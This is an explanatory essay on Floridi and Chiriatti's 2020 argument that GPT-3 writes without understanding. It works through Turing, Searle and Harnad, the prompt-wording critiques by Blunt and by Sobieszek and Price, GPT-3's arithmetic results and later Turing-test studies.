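# Whether GPT-3-class language models have meaning or understanding: Floridi and Chiriatti's argument and its critics

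## What is a GPT-3-class model, and what could it mean for one to understand?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI introduced it in 2020. Later that year, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti argued that GPT-3 writes well without understanding anything. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists still disagree about whether such systems produce meaningful language, and about what would count as evidence either way. The dispute now concerns GPT-3-class models in general, meaning large neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, together with later systems built on that training.

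### How GPT-3 produces text

GPT-3 processes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. The вocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the network picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

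Suppose a model is given the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three continuations are possible. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| fashion | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| romance | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The software could always take the most probable word, but more often it samples, drawing a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "fashion" turns up in about one run out of five. The next round then starts from "Paris is the capital of fashion", and the rest of the paragraph may be entirely different. A setting called temperature, T, controls how even the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 it squares the three probabilities,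 giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. These sum to 0.54, so "France" gets 0.49/0.54, or about 0.91. At T = 2 it takes square roots, which narrows the gaps. Because the software usually samples, anyone who quotes a model's answer as evidence is usually quoting one draw, and the same prompt may give a different answer next time.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe how OpenAI set these parameters by training the network on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages, with the rest from books and English Wikipedia. At each point, an algorithm compared the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusted the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The network is a transformer, a design that includes a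 mechanism called attention, which lets the network use information from other words when processing each word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can link "it" to "class".

This procedure does not train the model specifically to answer questions. After "What is the capital of France?" the model might write "Paris", or it might write "What is the capital of Spain?", since quiz sheets on the web contain runs of questions. Users get answers by shaping the prompt. Brown and colleagues compared prompts containing only an instruction with prompts that also contained as many worked examples as would fit within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit, usually 10 to 100. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.4% right from the instruction alone and 41.5% right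 with many examples, although its parameters were the same in both cases. A poor answer can therefore be due to the prompt as much as to something the model lacks.

### What later systems added

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. Millière and Buckner describe it as "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Brown and colleagues expected text prediction alone to run into limits. They pointed out that such models are "not grounded in other domains of experience", such as video or physical interaction, and suggested having models learn from human judgments and adding images.

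Developers have since done both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made GPT-3 more like an assistant. Its researchers collected demonstrations of good responses, asked people to compare pairs of the model's outputs, and used those preferences as a reward signal for further training. This fine-tuning keeps the architecture the same and adjusts the parameters so that the model produces outputs people prefer. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are also trained on prediction first and then fine-tuned. Many newer models also take images as input, and many have been trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

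*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that repeatedly calls the model, runs the tools it requests (such as a web search or a piece of code) and feeds the results back to the model. Such an agent can work through a long task without a person steering each step.

An argument about "language models" may therefore hold for some of these systems and fail for others. If it depends on the model having trained only on text, it applies to GPT-3 but may not apply to a model that also trained on images. If it depends on the model being a computer program, it applies to all of them, including the agents. Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. Fine-tuning adds other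 objectives, and even a base model's training objective doesn't fully describe what the model ends up doing. A network trained only on prediction may have learned to translate, for example. Their point rules out a quick argument against understanding, but it doesn't support the claim that models understand.

### Three questions about one sentence

When a model writes "Paris is the capital of France," we can ask three different questions: whether the sentence means anything, whether any state inside the model represents Paris or its relation to France, and whether the model understands what it has written. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

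A rubber stamp that prints those six words produces a meaningful, true English sentence because of how English speakers use the words. Nothing inside the stamp is about Paris, and nobody would credit it with understanding.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions for representation on which theories have largely converged: an internal state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in producing its behavior. The state must also be capable of being wrong. A car's navigation unit plausibly meets all three conditions. Its stored map carries information about the roads around Paris, guides the spoken directions, and can be out of date. But few drivers would say that the unit understands where Paris is. To test whether a language model represents where Paris is, researchers can find a pattern of activity that carries the information,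 alter it, and see whether the model's answers about Paris change to match.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to pin down, because people mean different things by it. Some mean an ability, such as inferring that Lyon is not the capital. Others require a grasp of what "Paris" refers to, or conscious experience. A person who requires consciousness can accept that the model's sentence is true and that its internal states represent France, and still deny that it understands anything. Someone else might hold that readers supply all the meaning in the model's sentences and yet accept that the network contains a working map of Europe.

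### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) tried to avoid disputes over such words by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and must decide which is the woman. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't reveal which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. She can say that she is the woman, but this is of little use because the man can say the same. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

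Turing also made a forecast, using a less demanding standard. He predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that average interrogators, given five minutes to ask their questions, would identify the machine correctly at most 70% of the time. He was too optimistic about both the date and the storage. GPT-3's parameters, at 16 binary digits each, take up nearly three thousand times the storage he predicted. But Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests.

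Turing offered the imitation game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Someone who still wants to know whether a machine understands can reasonably object that passing the game shows only that it can write like a person.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of that reply in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His example was Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would print "no", although the story never mentions whether he did. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. Searle called this position "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program has a mind. He did not object to using computers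 as tools for studying minds.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. Rules in English tell him how to match symbols in the second batch to those in the first by their shapes, and which shapes to hand back in response to the third. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program does, so he argues that running the program cannot be enough for understanding. He concludes that formal symbol manipulations have "only a syntax but no semantics", because the rules deal with the symbols' forms and don't determine what the symbols mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese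 Room Argument*, the argument's wider target is functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of.

One of the objections Searle discussed, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders might respond that the man now contains a subsystem that understands Chinese, separate from the one that understands English. Searle asks what evidence they have for this. Through the English subsystem, the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem has only rules about which squiggle follows which. The only evidence that it understands Chinese is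 its outward behavior, and the dispute is about whether such behavior is enough.

Searle's memorizing step is weaker than he makes it sound, because it assumes that a process inside a person cannot understand anything the person does not, which a defender of the systems reply would deny. His complaint about evidence is better. Good answers alone do not show that the system understands, though the man's ignorance does not show that it understands nothing.

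The robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it perceives and acts. Searle remarks that anyone who adds these causal relations with the outside world already concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where he sees only more Chinese symbols and does not know that some come from the camera or that some he sends out drive the motors. He argues similarly that if a man simulated a Chinese speaker's brain by opening and closing valves on water pipes in the pattern of its neurons, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

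Searle accepts that machines can think, because he holds that brains are machines and that they think. He denies that a program could be sufficient for thinking by itself, without causal powers like those of the brain. He leaves it as an empirical question what else might have such powers.

GPT-3 fits Searle's Chinese room well, since a clerk with its parameters on paper could in principle work out each token by hand. Each token would take roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions, or about eleven thousand years at one per second. The story may be persuasive partly because readers picture a much smaller job. If Searle is right, his argument applies equally to GPT-3 and to a later model with a camera and a web browser, which would only bring in more symbols. The argument is also too general for the quality of a model's answers to count for or against it, because Searle stipulates that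 the room's answers are perfect.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad started from Searle's example and asked a narrower question, which was how symbols could have meaning for a system that manipulates them by shape alone. A reader's thoughts have meaning without anyone else interpreting them, unlike the words in a book, which depend on readers for their meaning.

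Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Every entry explains unknown characters using other unknown characters. Harnad considers this difficult but perhaps possible, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and on knowledge of the world. Now suppose the learner has no first language. The search becomes what he calls a merry-go-round, in which symbols connect only to other symbols. Harnad thinks this second task is impossible and closer to the situation of a purely symbolic program. In a note he adds that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. He wrote this thirty years before GPT-3, but the point seems to apply to its training data.

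Unlike Searle, Harnad proposes a remedy, which starts with the senses. A system could learn to pick out horses by their appearance, using internal copies of its sensory input and learned detectors for the features that distinguish horses from everything else. The name "horse" would then be connected to that ability. If "stripes" were connected to the senses in the same way, the definition "zebra = horse and stripes" would connect "zebra" to them too, and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognize one at first sight. Only some words therefore need direct contact with the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words must be grounded directly before definitions can supply the rest. Harnad also proposes a stricter version of Turing's test, the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must identify and handle objects as well as converse about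 them.

It is not obvious whether Harnad's 1990 argument applies to GPT-3. He aimed it at symbol systems, programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols, and held that neural networks escape the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Searle's criticism covers both kinds of AI, while Harnad's covers only the symbolic kind. GPT-3 is a neural network, but the networks in Harnad's proposal learn from sensory input paired with names, and GPT-3 learns from tokens alone. His reasoning therefore seems to apply to GPT-3 even if his wording does not, and Millière and Buckner accordingly treat language models as facing a version of the problem. On Harnad's view, unlike Searle's, adding a camera could make a difference. A model trained on pictures with captions has at least some of the connection between words and sensory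 input that Harnad asked for, though philosophers still dispute whether meaning requires it.

Harnad also thought that a lack of grounding would show in a program's behavior. He describes programs that answer sensible questions about a scene but turn out not to "know" that a telephone stays where it is after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought such blunders, unlike ordinary gaps in human knowledge, cast doubt on whether the program had any knowledge at all. Brown and colleagues noticed a similar problem in GPT-3, which did well on some tests of everyday physics but had trouble with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?"

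## What did Floridi and Chiriatti argue?

Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) tried GPT-3 during its trial release, which began in June 2020, and reported the results in *GPT-3*, a commentary in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Floridi was then at the Oxford Internet Institute and Chiriatti at IBM Italy. They wrote that GPT-3 writes better than many people but is no more intelligent than an old typewriter. It isn't immediately obvious which parts of the paper support the typewriter comparison.

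### Mowed lawns and semantic questions

Floridi and Chiriatti begin with an example in which either Alice, a person, or Ambrogio, a robotic mower, has mowed a lawn. The two have different bodies, process information differently and behave differently, but nobody can infer with full certainty from the lawn which of them mowed it.

Floridi and Chiriatti borrow the term "reversible" from computing. A process is reversible if you can work out its input from its output. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible because an output of 1 can only have come from a 0. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate is irreversible. It outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so an output of 1 could have come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0. Mowing is also irreversible, since more than one mower could have left the same lawn.

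Floridi and Chiriatti then treat a question as the process and its answer as the output, and ask whether one can tell from the answer if a human or a machine produced it. They call a question irreversible if one can't. In their view, arithmetic ("2 + 2 = ?"), factual questions (the capital of France) and yes-or-no questions (do you like ice cream?) are all irreversible, even when the answer is wrong. One of Turing's specimen exchanges is a good example. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A careless person could make that mistake, and so could a machine imitating one. But Turing also remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, so sums can sometimes reveal who is answering, at least when a person is imitating a machine.

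Other questions, which Floridi and Chiriatti call semantic questions, "require understanding and perhaps even experience of both the meaning and the context", and the answers may reveal their source. Their examples are "how many feet can you fit in a shoe?" and "what sorts of things can you do with a shoe?" They add the qualification "at least until now".

Floridi had seen judges choose poor questions when he served as a judge in a test of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some people claimed had passed the Turing test in 2014. A BBC journalist asked "do you believe in God?" and "do you like ice-cream?", and Floridi comments that a machine tossing coins could pass a test made of such questions.

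### The three tests

Floridi and Chiriatti first gave examples of what GPT-3 did well. They gave it the opening sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished last novel, in which a carriage overturns on a rough lane. GPT-3's continuation differed from Austen's, notably in the effects of the accident, but they thought a writer who knew only that first sentence could reasonably assume injuries. They also gave it four lines of a Dante sonnet in Italian and found the result "intriguing", although they supposed that most of its training text was in English.

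They then ran three tests, with mathematical, semantic and ethical prompts.

For the mathematical test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 to solve x + 4 = 10, and it correctly answered 6. When they asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000, it answered 50000 instead of 60000. They concluded that anyone tempted to use it for math would do better with the free calculator on a phone.

Floridi and Chiriatti used the shoe question for their semantic test, which they also call the Turing test. GPT-3 continued the prompt as a scene instead of replying with a number. In the scene, a boy says he doesn't know and asks how many, and a man tells him ten. The boy then asks how many inches are in a yard, the man again says ten, and the boy wonders why anyone asked him about the shoe. They describe this output as "irrelevant bits of language".

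In their ethical prompt, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 what it thought about Black people. It produced a racist text resembling a report of an interview, in which an unnamed man says that he would rather keep away from Black people and defends his use of racial slurs. Floridi and Chiriatti expected something of the kind, since GPT-3 had learned from human writing. They also tried prompts about stereotypes and report, without giving figures, that GPT-3's output regularly seemed to endorse the stereotypes.

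*Imitating Imitation*, a reply last updated in 2021, notes that Floridi and Chiriatti do not state how many prompts they tried in these tests, what temperature they used, or whether the shoe dialogue was typical of GPT-3's responses. The dialogue may have been an unusually poor sample. Floridi and Chiriatti give no human answers for comparison and do not specify what a good answer to the shoe question would have been. The tests may also have been unfair to GPT-3, because the wording and punctuation of a prompt affect the text that follows.

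Even if we take the three tests at face value, only the shoe question uses the idea of reversibility. It is the only published case of an answer that was supposed to show a machine was responding. The equations are mathematical questions, and under the paper's own classification, nobody can tell who answered such questions from the answers, whether right or wrong. The ethical prompt produced remarks that many people have made, and Floridi and Chiriatti joke grimly that GPT-3 passed the "racist Turing Test".

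### Two arguments against understanding

After the tests, Floridi and Chiriatti write that GPT-3 is an extraordinary piece of technology, but only as intelligent, conscious, aware and perceptive "as an old typewriter". They call it uninformed science fiction to see GPT-3 as the beginning of a general form of artificial intelligence. They do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but the text contains two arguments that are easy to run together. The argument from the tests goes roughly like this:

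1. A system that understands a question about everyday things will answer it sensibly.
2. GPT-3 did not answer the shoe question sensibly.
3. So GPT-3 did not understand the shoe question.
4. The shoe question is a fair sample of questions that depend on meaning and context.
5. So GPT-3 does not understand meaning and context.

The argument from the mechanism does not mention any particular answer:

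1. GPT-3 produces text solely by using statistical associations among words.
2. Using such associations is not understanding, however good the resulting text is.
3. So GPT-3 understands nothing, whatever it writes.

The first premise of the argument from the tests is easy to confuse with the definition of a semantic question. If a question requires understanding, whoever answers it well must understand it, but someone who answers badly may understand it too, just as many fit people lose marathons even though winning one requires fitness. The argument therefore also needs to assume that a system with understanding would have answered well. Floridi and Chiriatti come close to stating this when they write that failing Turing's game disqualifies a machine from being intelligent. But the assumption is plausible only if the system was trying to answer the question, whereas GPT-3 was continuing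 a piece of text.

The argument from the mechanism rests mainly on one sentence in the paper. Floridi and Chiriatti write that GPT-3 does not understand the semantics or context of a request, but has "only a syntactic (statistical) capacity to associate words", and so it produces irrelevant language when they ask about the shoe. Here they use the lack of understanding to explain the bad answer, rather than inferring it from the answer. They also assert it several pages earlier, before any of the tests, writing that GPT-3 continues a prompt "without any understanding" and comparing it to Google, which finds relevant pages without understanding the query.

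Floridi and Chiriatti's comparison of GPT-3 to a typewriter rests on their argument about its mechanism. Failing the shoe question might suggest that GPT-3 lacked some everyday knowledge, but it wouldn't show that GPT-3 understood nothing, any more than a child's failure at long division shows that the child cannot count. It would show even less about consciousness or awareness, which the tests did not examine. A typewriter cannot solve x + 4 = 10 or continue Dante, so the comparison makes sense only to someone who already thinks that what GPT-3 can write is irrelevant to whether it understands. Floridi and Chiriatti do think this, and write that remarkable outputs mean "nothing" about the true intelligence of the systems that produce them.

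So the argument depends on the two premises about the mechanism, and the paper does little to defend either. Floridi and Chiriatti could have used Searle's Chinese room to support the claim that associating words is not understanding, but they do not cite it. Anyone who infers from GPT-3's training alone that it only associates words commits the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. It is also unclear how much "syntactic (statistical)" covers. Searle's clerk follows rules about the shapes of symbols, while GPT-3 has learned which words people use together, and some philosophers and linguists think these patterns of use carry at least part of what words mean.

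### Decoupling

The paper does offer a general view of AI in support, which Floridi had set out in *Digital's Cleaving Power and Its Consequences* (2017). There he argued that digital technology separates things that people had always found together, such as location and presence. A person can sit in a coffee shop and be present, in the sense of interacting with others, on a Facebook page. Floridi thinks that AI, similarly, is about "decoupling successful problem solving from any need to be intelligent", and that it succeeds only when it manages this. Many people think the opposite, that AI builds intelligence into machines.

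Floridi starts from the founding document of artificial intelligence, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues described the aim as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Floridi points out that this is a counterfactual, so a machine that behaves this way isn't necessarily intelligent. A river finds a good path to the lake and clears obstacles on the way, and we would think a person who did this intelligent, but the river isn't. A dishwasher doesn't clean dishes the way Floridi does, but its clean dishes look as good as his or better. His phone plays much better chess than he does, and he doubts it ever would have if engineers had waited for real artificial intelligence.

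In 2020 Floridi and Chiriatti presented GPT-3 as the latest step in what they describe as a divorce between successful engineered agency and biological intelligence. They discuss a remark from Professor Jefferson's 1949 Lister Oration, quoted by Turing, that we could not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by chance. GPT-3 could write a sonnet, but Floridi and Chiriatti suspect that this would not have troubled Jefferson. They take his point to be that what matters is how the machine produced the sonnet.

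Decoupling is a good reply to anyone who argues that GPT-3 must understand because it writes well. It shows that success at a task can come without intelligence, but not that GPT-3's success did. We judge that rivers and dishwashers aren't intelligent from how they work, not from their results. To put GPT-3 in the same group, Floridi and Chiriatti need to know enough about how it works to rule out understanding, which the argument from the mechanism was supposed to establish. Decoupling therefore supports the phrase "however good the resulting text is" but not the rest of the argument.

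### Is the Turing test necessary but not sufficient?

The same view leads Floridi and Chiriatti to treat Turing's game as a purely negative test. They call it "necessary but insufficient" because a machine that fails is not intelligent, but one that passes may not be either. Similarly, Ambrogio does not become like Alice in any way by mowing a lawn as well as she does.

Turing allowed that a machine could fail his test and still be intelligent. He acknowledged that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and called this objection to his game "a very strong one". He replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing claimed that holding a conversation with us is good grounds for attributing intelligence, not that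 only things that can do so are intelligent. An intelligent machine that refused to lie would lose the game as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. Floridi and Chiriatti don't describe the test because their readers will know it, but according to the same article, they must have something quite different in mind. Their published semantic test certainly differs from Turing's, since it consists of one prompt to one machine, with no human respondent for comparison.

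Their claim is easier to defend if read more narrowly. An English speaker who has worn shoes should be able to answer the shoe question, so failing it is evidence against that kind of understanding, though not against every kind of intelligence.

Passing a test might fail to prove understanding and still be evidence for it. Suppose someone gives a new model a 10% chance of understanding and a 50% chance of passing some demanding test. If failing would rule out understanding, the whole 10% must lie in the half of cases where the model passes, so a pass should raise the estimate to 0.10/0.50, or 20%. A pass could leave the estimate unchanged only if it started at zero, in which case a failure would not change it either. Floridi and Chiriatti can therefore say that a pass proves nothing, but they cannot treat failures as evidence against understanding while giving passes no weight. The Stanford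 Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing as holding a similar view, that success in his imitation game makes intelligence more probable, and more so when the games are long and the players skilled.

### If semantic questions no longer reveal the machine

Floridi and Chiriatti wrote that no AI system in 2020 could answer semantic questions without revealing that it was a machine. They added that this might change, partly because people are adapting more and more of the world to what machines can do.

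Language models have become considerably harder to tell from humans since Floridi and Chiriatti wrote. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-party game with 284 participants, in rounds of up to five minutes. When the prompt told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators judged it to be the human, over the real person, 73% of the time. Without the persona, they did so 36% of the time. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for spotting the machine. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, which were not the methods Floridi and Chiriatti had in mind.

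Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They had expected Finnish judges to detect the model because training data contains less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. In 14 exchanges, the judge relied on signs of having a body, senses and a physical location, which is close to the "experience" that Floridi and Chiriatti thought semantic questions might need. Right and wrong identifications were equally common in these exchanges. Fourteen is a small number, and the researchers sorted the exchanges by the judges' reasons, not their questions. Still, neither study gives evidence that asking about ordinary human experience remains a reliable way to identify the machine.

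The tests no longer provide evidence that models like these lack understanding, though they might still do so for the GPT-3 of 2020. To apply the argument to a later model, a critic would have to find questions that the model answers badly and that anyone with understanding would answer well, and repeat the search for each new model. The definition of a semantic question also has a problem. If these questions required understanding, a machine that answered them well would understand, which Floridi and Chiriatti deny. Their qualification "at least until now" avoids the contradiction, but it reduces the requirement to a fact about the technology of 2020, when the only things that could answer such questions happened to understand them.

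The argument from the mechanism never depended on the models' answers, so if it was sound in 2020, better answers do not weaken it. Its premise about word associations does need restating for models that also learn from images or from human judgments. Because no answer could count against the argument, its supporters need some other reason to accept it, which would have to come from an account of what understanding is. Floridi's later work, on how symbols get their meaning and on whether AI is a kind of agency without intelligence, provides part of such an account.

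### Cheap text

The last part of the paper predicts how GPT-3 would change writing, and none of these predictions depend on whether the model understands anything. Floridi and Chiriatti expected a new age of mass-produced "semantic artefacts", such as translations, minutes, manuals, newspaper articles and recipes, and called this the biggest change to the writing process since the word processor. The term "semantic" implies that these texts have meaning, which fits awkwardly with the paper's claim that the model has only syntax. The two ideas are compatible if the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the output, as it does when a rubber stamp prints a true sentence about Paris, but Floridi and Chiriatti do not explain where the meaning comes from.

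Floridi and Chiriatti thought writers would have less work, and noted that Microsoft had just replaced dozens of journalists at its news site MSN with automatic systems. Those who still wrote would need a new skill, which they called "prompt & collate", in place of cut and paste. Their example was a *Guardian* article that the newspaper had credited to GPT-3. The editors had obtained eight essays from the model, picked the best parts, and then cut and rearranged them. Floridi and Chiriatti stress that this work takes human intelligence. They expected readers to get used to not knowing whether a person or a machine had written a text, and mostly not to mind, just as few people care who mowed the lawn.

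Floridi and Chiriatti worried about the quantity of text that models like GPT-3 would produce. They predicted that once text cost almost nothing to produce, people would publish it because they could, leading to an "immense spread of semantic garbage", from cheap novels to articles in predatory journals. Advertisers would use the same tools to write clickbait aimed at particular readers. Propagandists would find it easier to lie convincingly because they could suit the style and vocabulary to their audience, and Floridi and Chiriatti expected this to increase polarization. Since readers often could not tell whether a person or a machine had written a text, they suggested that it might be necessary to mark the difference openly, as a restored ancient vase shows which parts are repairs, and to find new ways of deciding who is responsible for what a machine writes.

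## Did the three tests support the conclusion?

C. J. Blunt's reply to Floridi and Chiriatti, *Imitating Imitation*, accepts their warnings about cheaply produced text but rejects the conclusions they drew from their tests. Blunt argues that the wording of the prompts, mainly one punctuation mark, spoiled the semantic and ethical tests, and that the mathematical test missed something GPT-3 could do.

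### A stray quotation mark

The prompt in the semantic test began with a lower-case letter and ended, after the question mark, with a closing quotation mark that had no matching opening mark. On a web page, such a mark usually ends a line of speech in a story or news report, and the text after it continues the story. GPT-3 likewise continued with a boy's reply in quotation marks. Blunt also thinks the result was relevant, since "feet" can mean parts of the body or units of length, and the boy's question about inches in a yard continues the play on measurement. This reading may be generous, because a model that had failed to follow the question could have written much the same thing.

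Blunt had no access to GPT-3 and tried the prompt on GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor. With the quotation mark in place, GPT-2 also wrote fiction. In one output, a woman takes a size 10½ from a rack and the customer wonders whether a 14 would have been better. When Blunt put "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, GPT-2 wrote "One" on the first attempt and attributed it to H. L. Mencken.

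Adam Sobieszek and Tadeusz Price (2022) explain the general mistake with a comparison. Suppose a psychologist wants to know how people answer a question, so she searches the web for it and records whatever comes next. Some of the results will be answers, but others will be further questions or the rest of a story, because she hasn't asked anyone. Typing a bare question into GPT-3 is similar. When Sobieszek and Price gave it only the shoe question, its output drifted into irrelevant text. When their prompt made clear that an answer should follow, "one" became the most probable continuation. This is better evidence than another quoted output because they looked at the model's probabilities, not just a single sample.

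It is less clear what the answer "one" shows. Blunt, whose cat has put all four feet into a shoe, thinks the right answer depends on the shoe and the feet. Blunt also got GPT-2 to answer "One" simply by putting two silly questions before the shoe question, about how many cats fit in a car and how giraffes can perturb a lion, each with the answer "One". GPT-2 then wrote more questions, including how many legs a giraffe has and how many months are in a year, and answered "One" to those as well.

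So a sensible answer to the shoe question doesn't show that whoever gave it understands shoes. This is a problem for Floridi and Chiriatti, who thought such answers could reveal their source, and for anyone who cites the re-prompted answer as proof that GPT-3 understood the question.

### The racist interview

The ethical prompt ended with the same stray mark, and GPT-3 again continued the text, this time with what looks like an interview report. Blunt argues that the racist opinions in it belong to a character. A police officer can record a suspect's racist remarks without endorsing them, and the answer "ten" in the shoe dialogue also came from a character. Sobieszek and Price go further, arguing that no prompt could have made GPT-3 answer as itself, because its training text contained nothing about GPT-3.

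Blunt prints GPT-2's first four answers to this question. None is as hostile as the interview, and two are written as if the respondent is Black. But the prompts, as printed, differ from the one in the test. They begin with a capital letter and lack the stray mark, and two use "think of" instead of "think about". Blunt argues that such details matter, so the comparison is weak. Even with identical prompts, four outputs from a much smaller model would be weak evidence about GPT-3.

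Floridi and Chiriatti's practical worry is still justified. Blunt agrees that GPT-3 can produce vile text, and a racist interview can do harm regardless of whose opinions it contains. But the ethics test had no bearing on whether GPT-3 understands. Racists understand the words they use, so a system could fail every test of ethics and still understand the questions. Most people now use assistants that developers have fine-tuned to answer questions. A racist answer from one of these would be better evidence of a fault than GPT-3's interview was, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the assistant failed to understand.

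### Could GPT-3 add?

Floridi and Chiriatti reported one equation that GPT-3 solved and one that it got wrong. Brown and colleagues had already tested its arithmetic on 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions. With three digits, it got 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions. Accuracy dropped to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five.

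GPT-3's failure to solve the equation was predictable from these test results. Solving it requires subtracting 40000 from 100000, which has more digits than any problem in the tests. The prompt also had no worked examples, and on four-digit addition GPT-3 scored 4% with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with many.

Blunt finds the successes more interesting. There are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, so a system relying on memory alone would need to store about 800,000 sums to score 80%. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their tests and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than memory. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit problems only about half the time and did much worse on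 everything harder. Blunt takes all this to suggest that GPT-3 had formed "an embedded mathematical model" of small sums, although nobody had programmed it to calculate.

The search covered only sums written with a plus or minus sign and an equals sign, or in the equivalent words, so it would have missed sums set out in columns or tables. GPT-3 clearly relied partly on memory for sums with larger numbers. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), researchers gave GPT-3 the sum 12345678 + 87654321, which it got right. When they removed the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. They guessed that the first sum appears on many web pages and the second on few. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, likewise reports that models do better on arithmetic when the numbers are common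 in text. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2b, a small later model, adds numbers of different lengths, and finds that it has not learned general rules for doing so.

GPT-3 therefore seems to have learned more than a list of sums, but not the full procedure children learn at school. Blunt's description is fair if the embedded model can be incomplete.

Current models are far beyond this. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. They show that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent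 grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Floridi and Chiriatti advised people to use the calculator on their phone instead of GPT-3, but no calculator could have produced these proofs. A correct answer in arithmetic may now reveal less about the model than it did in 2020, since many systems can pass the calculation to another program.

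### What unreliable answers show

In Floridi and Chiriatti's defense, someone who understands a question usually still understands it after a small change of wording, but GPT-3's answers often changed completely. This unreliability is evidence against understanding, even if some other wording gets a good answer.

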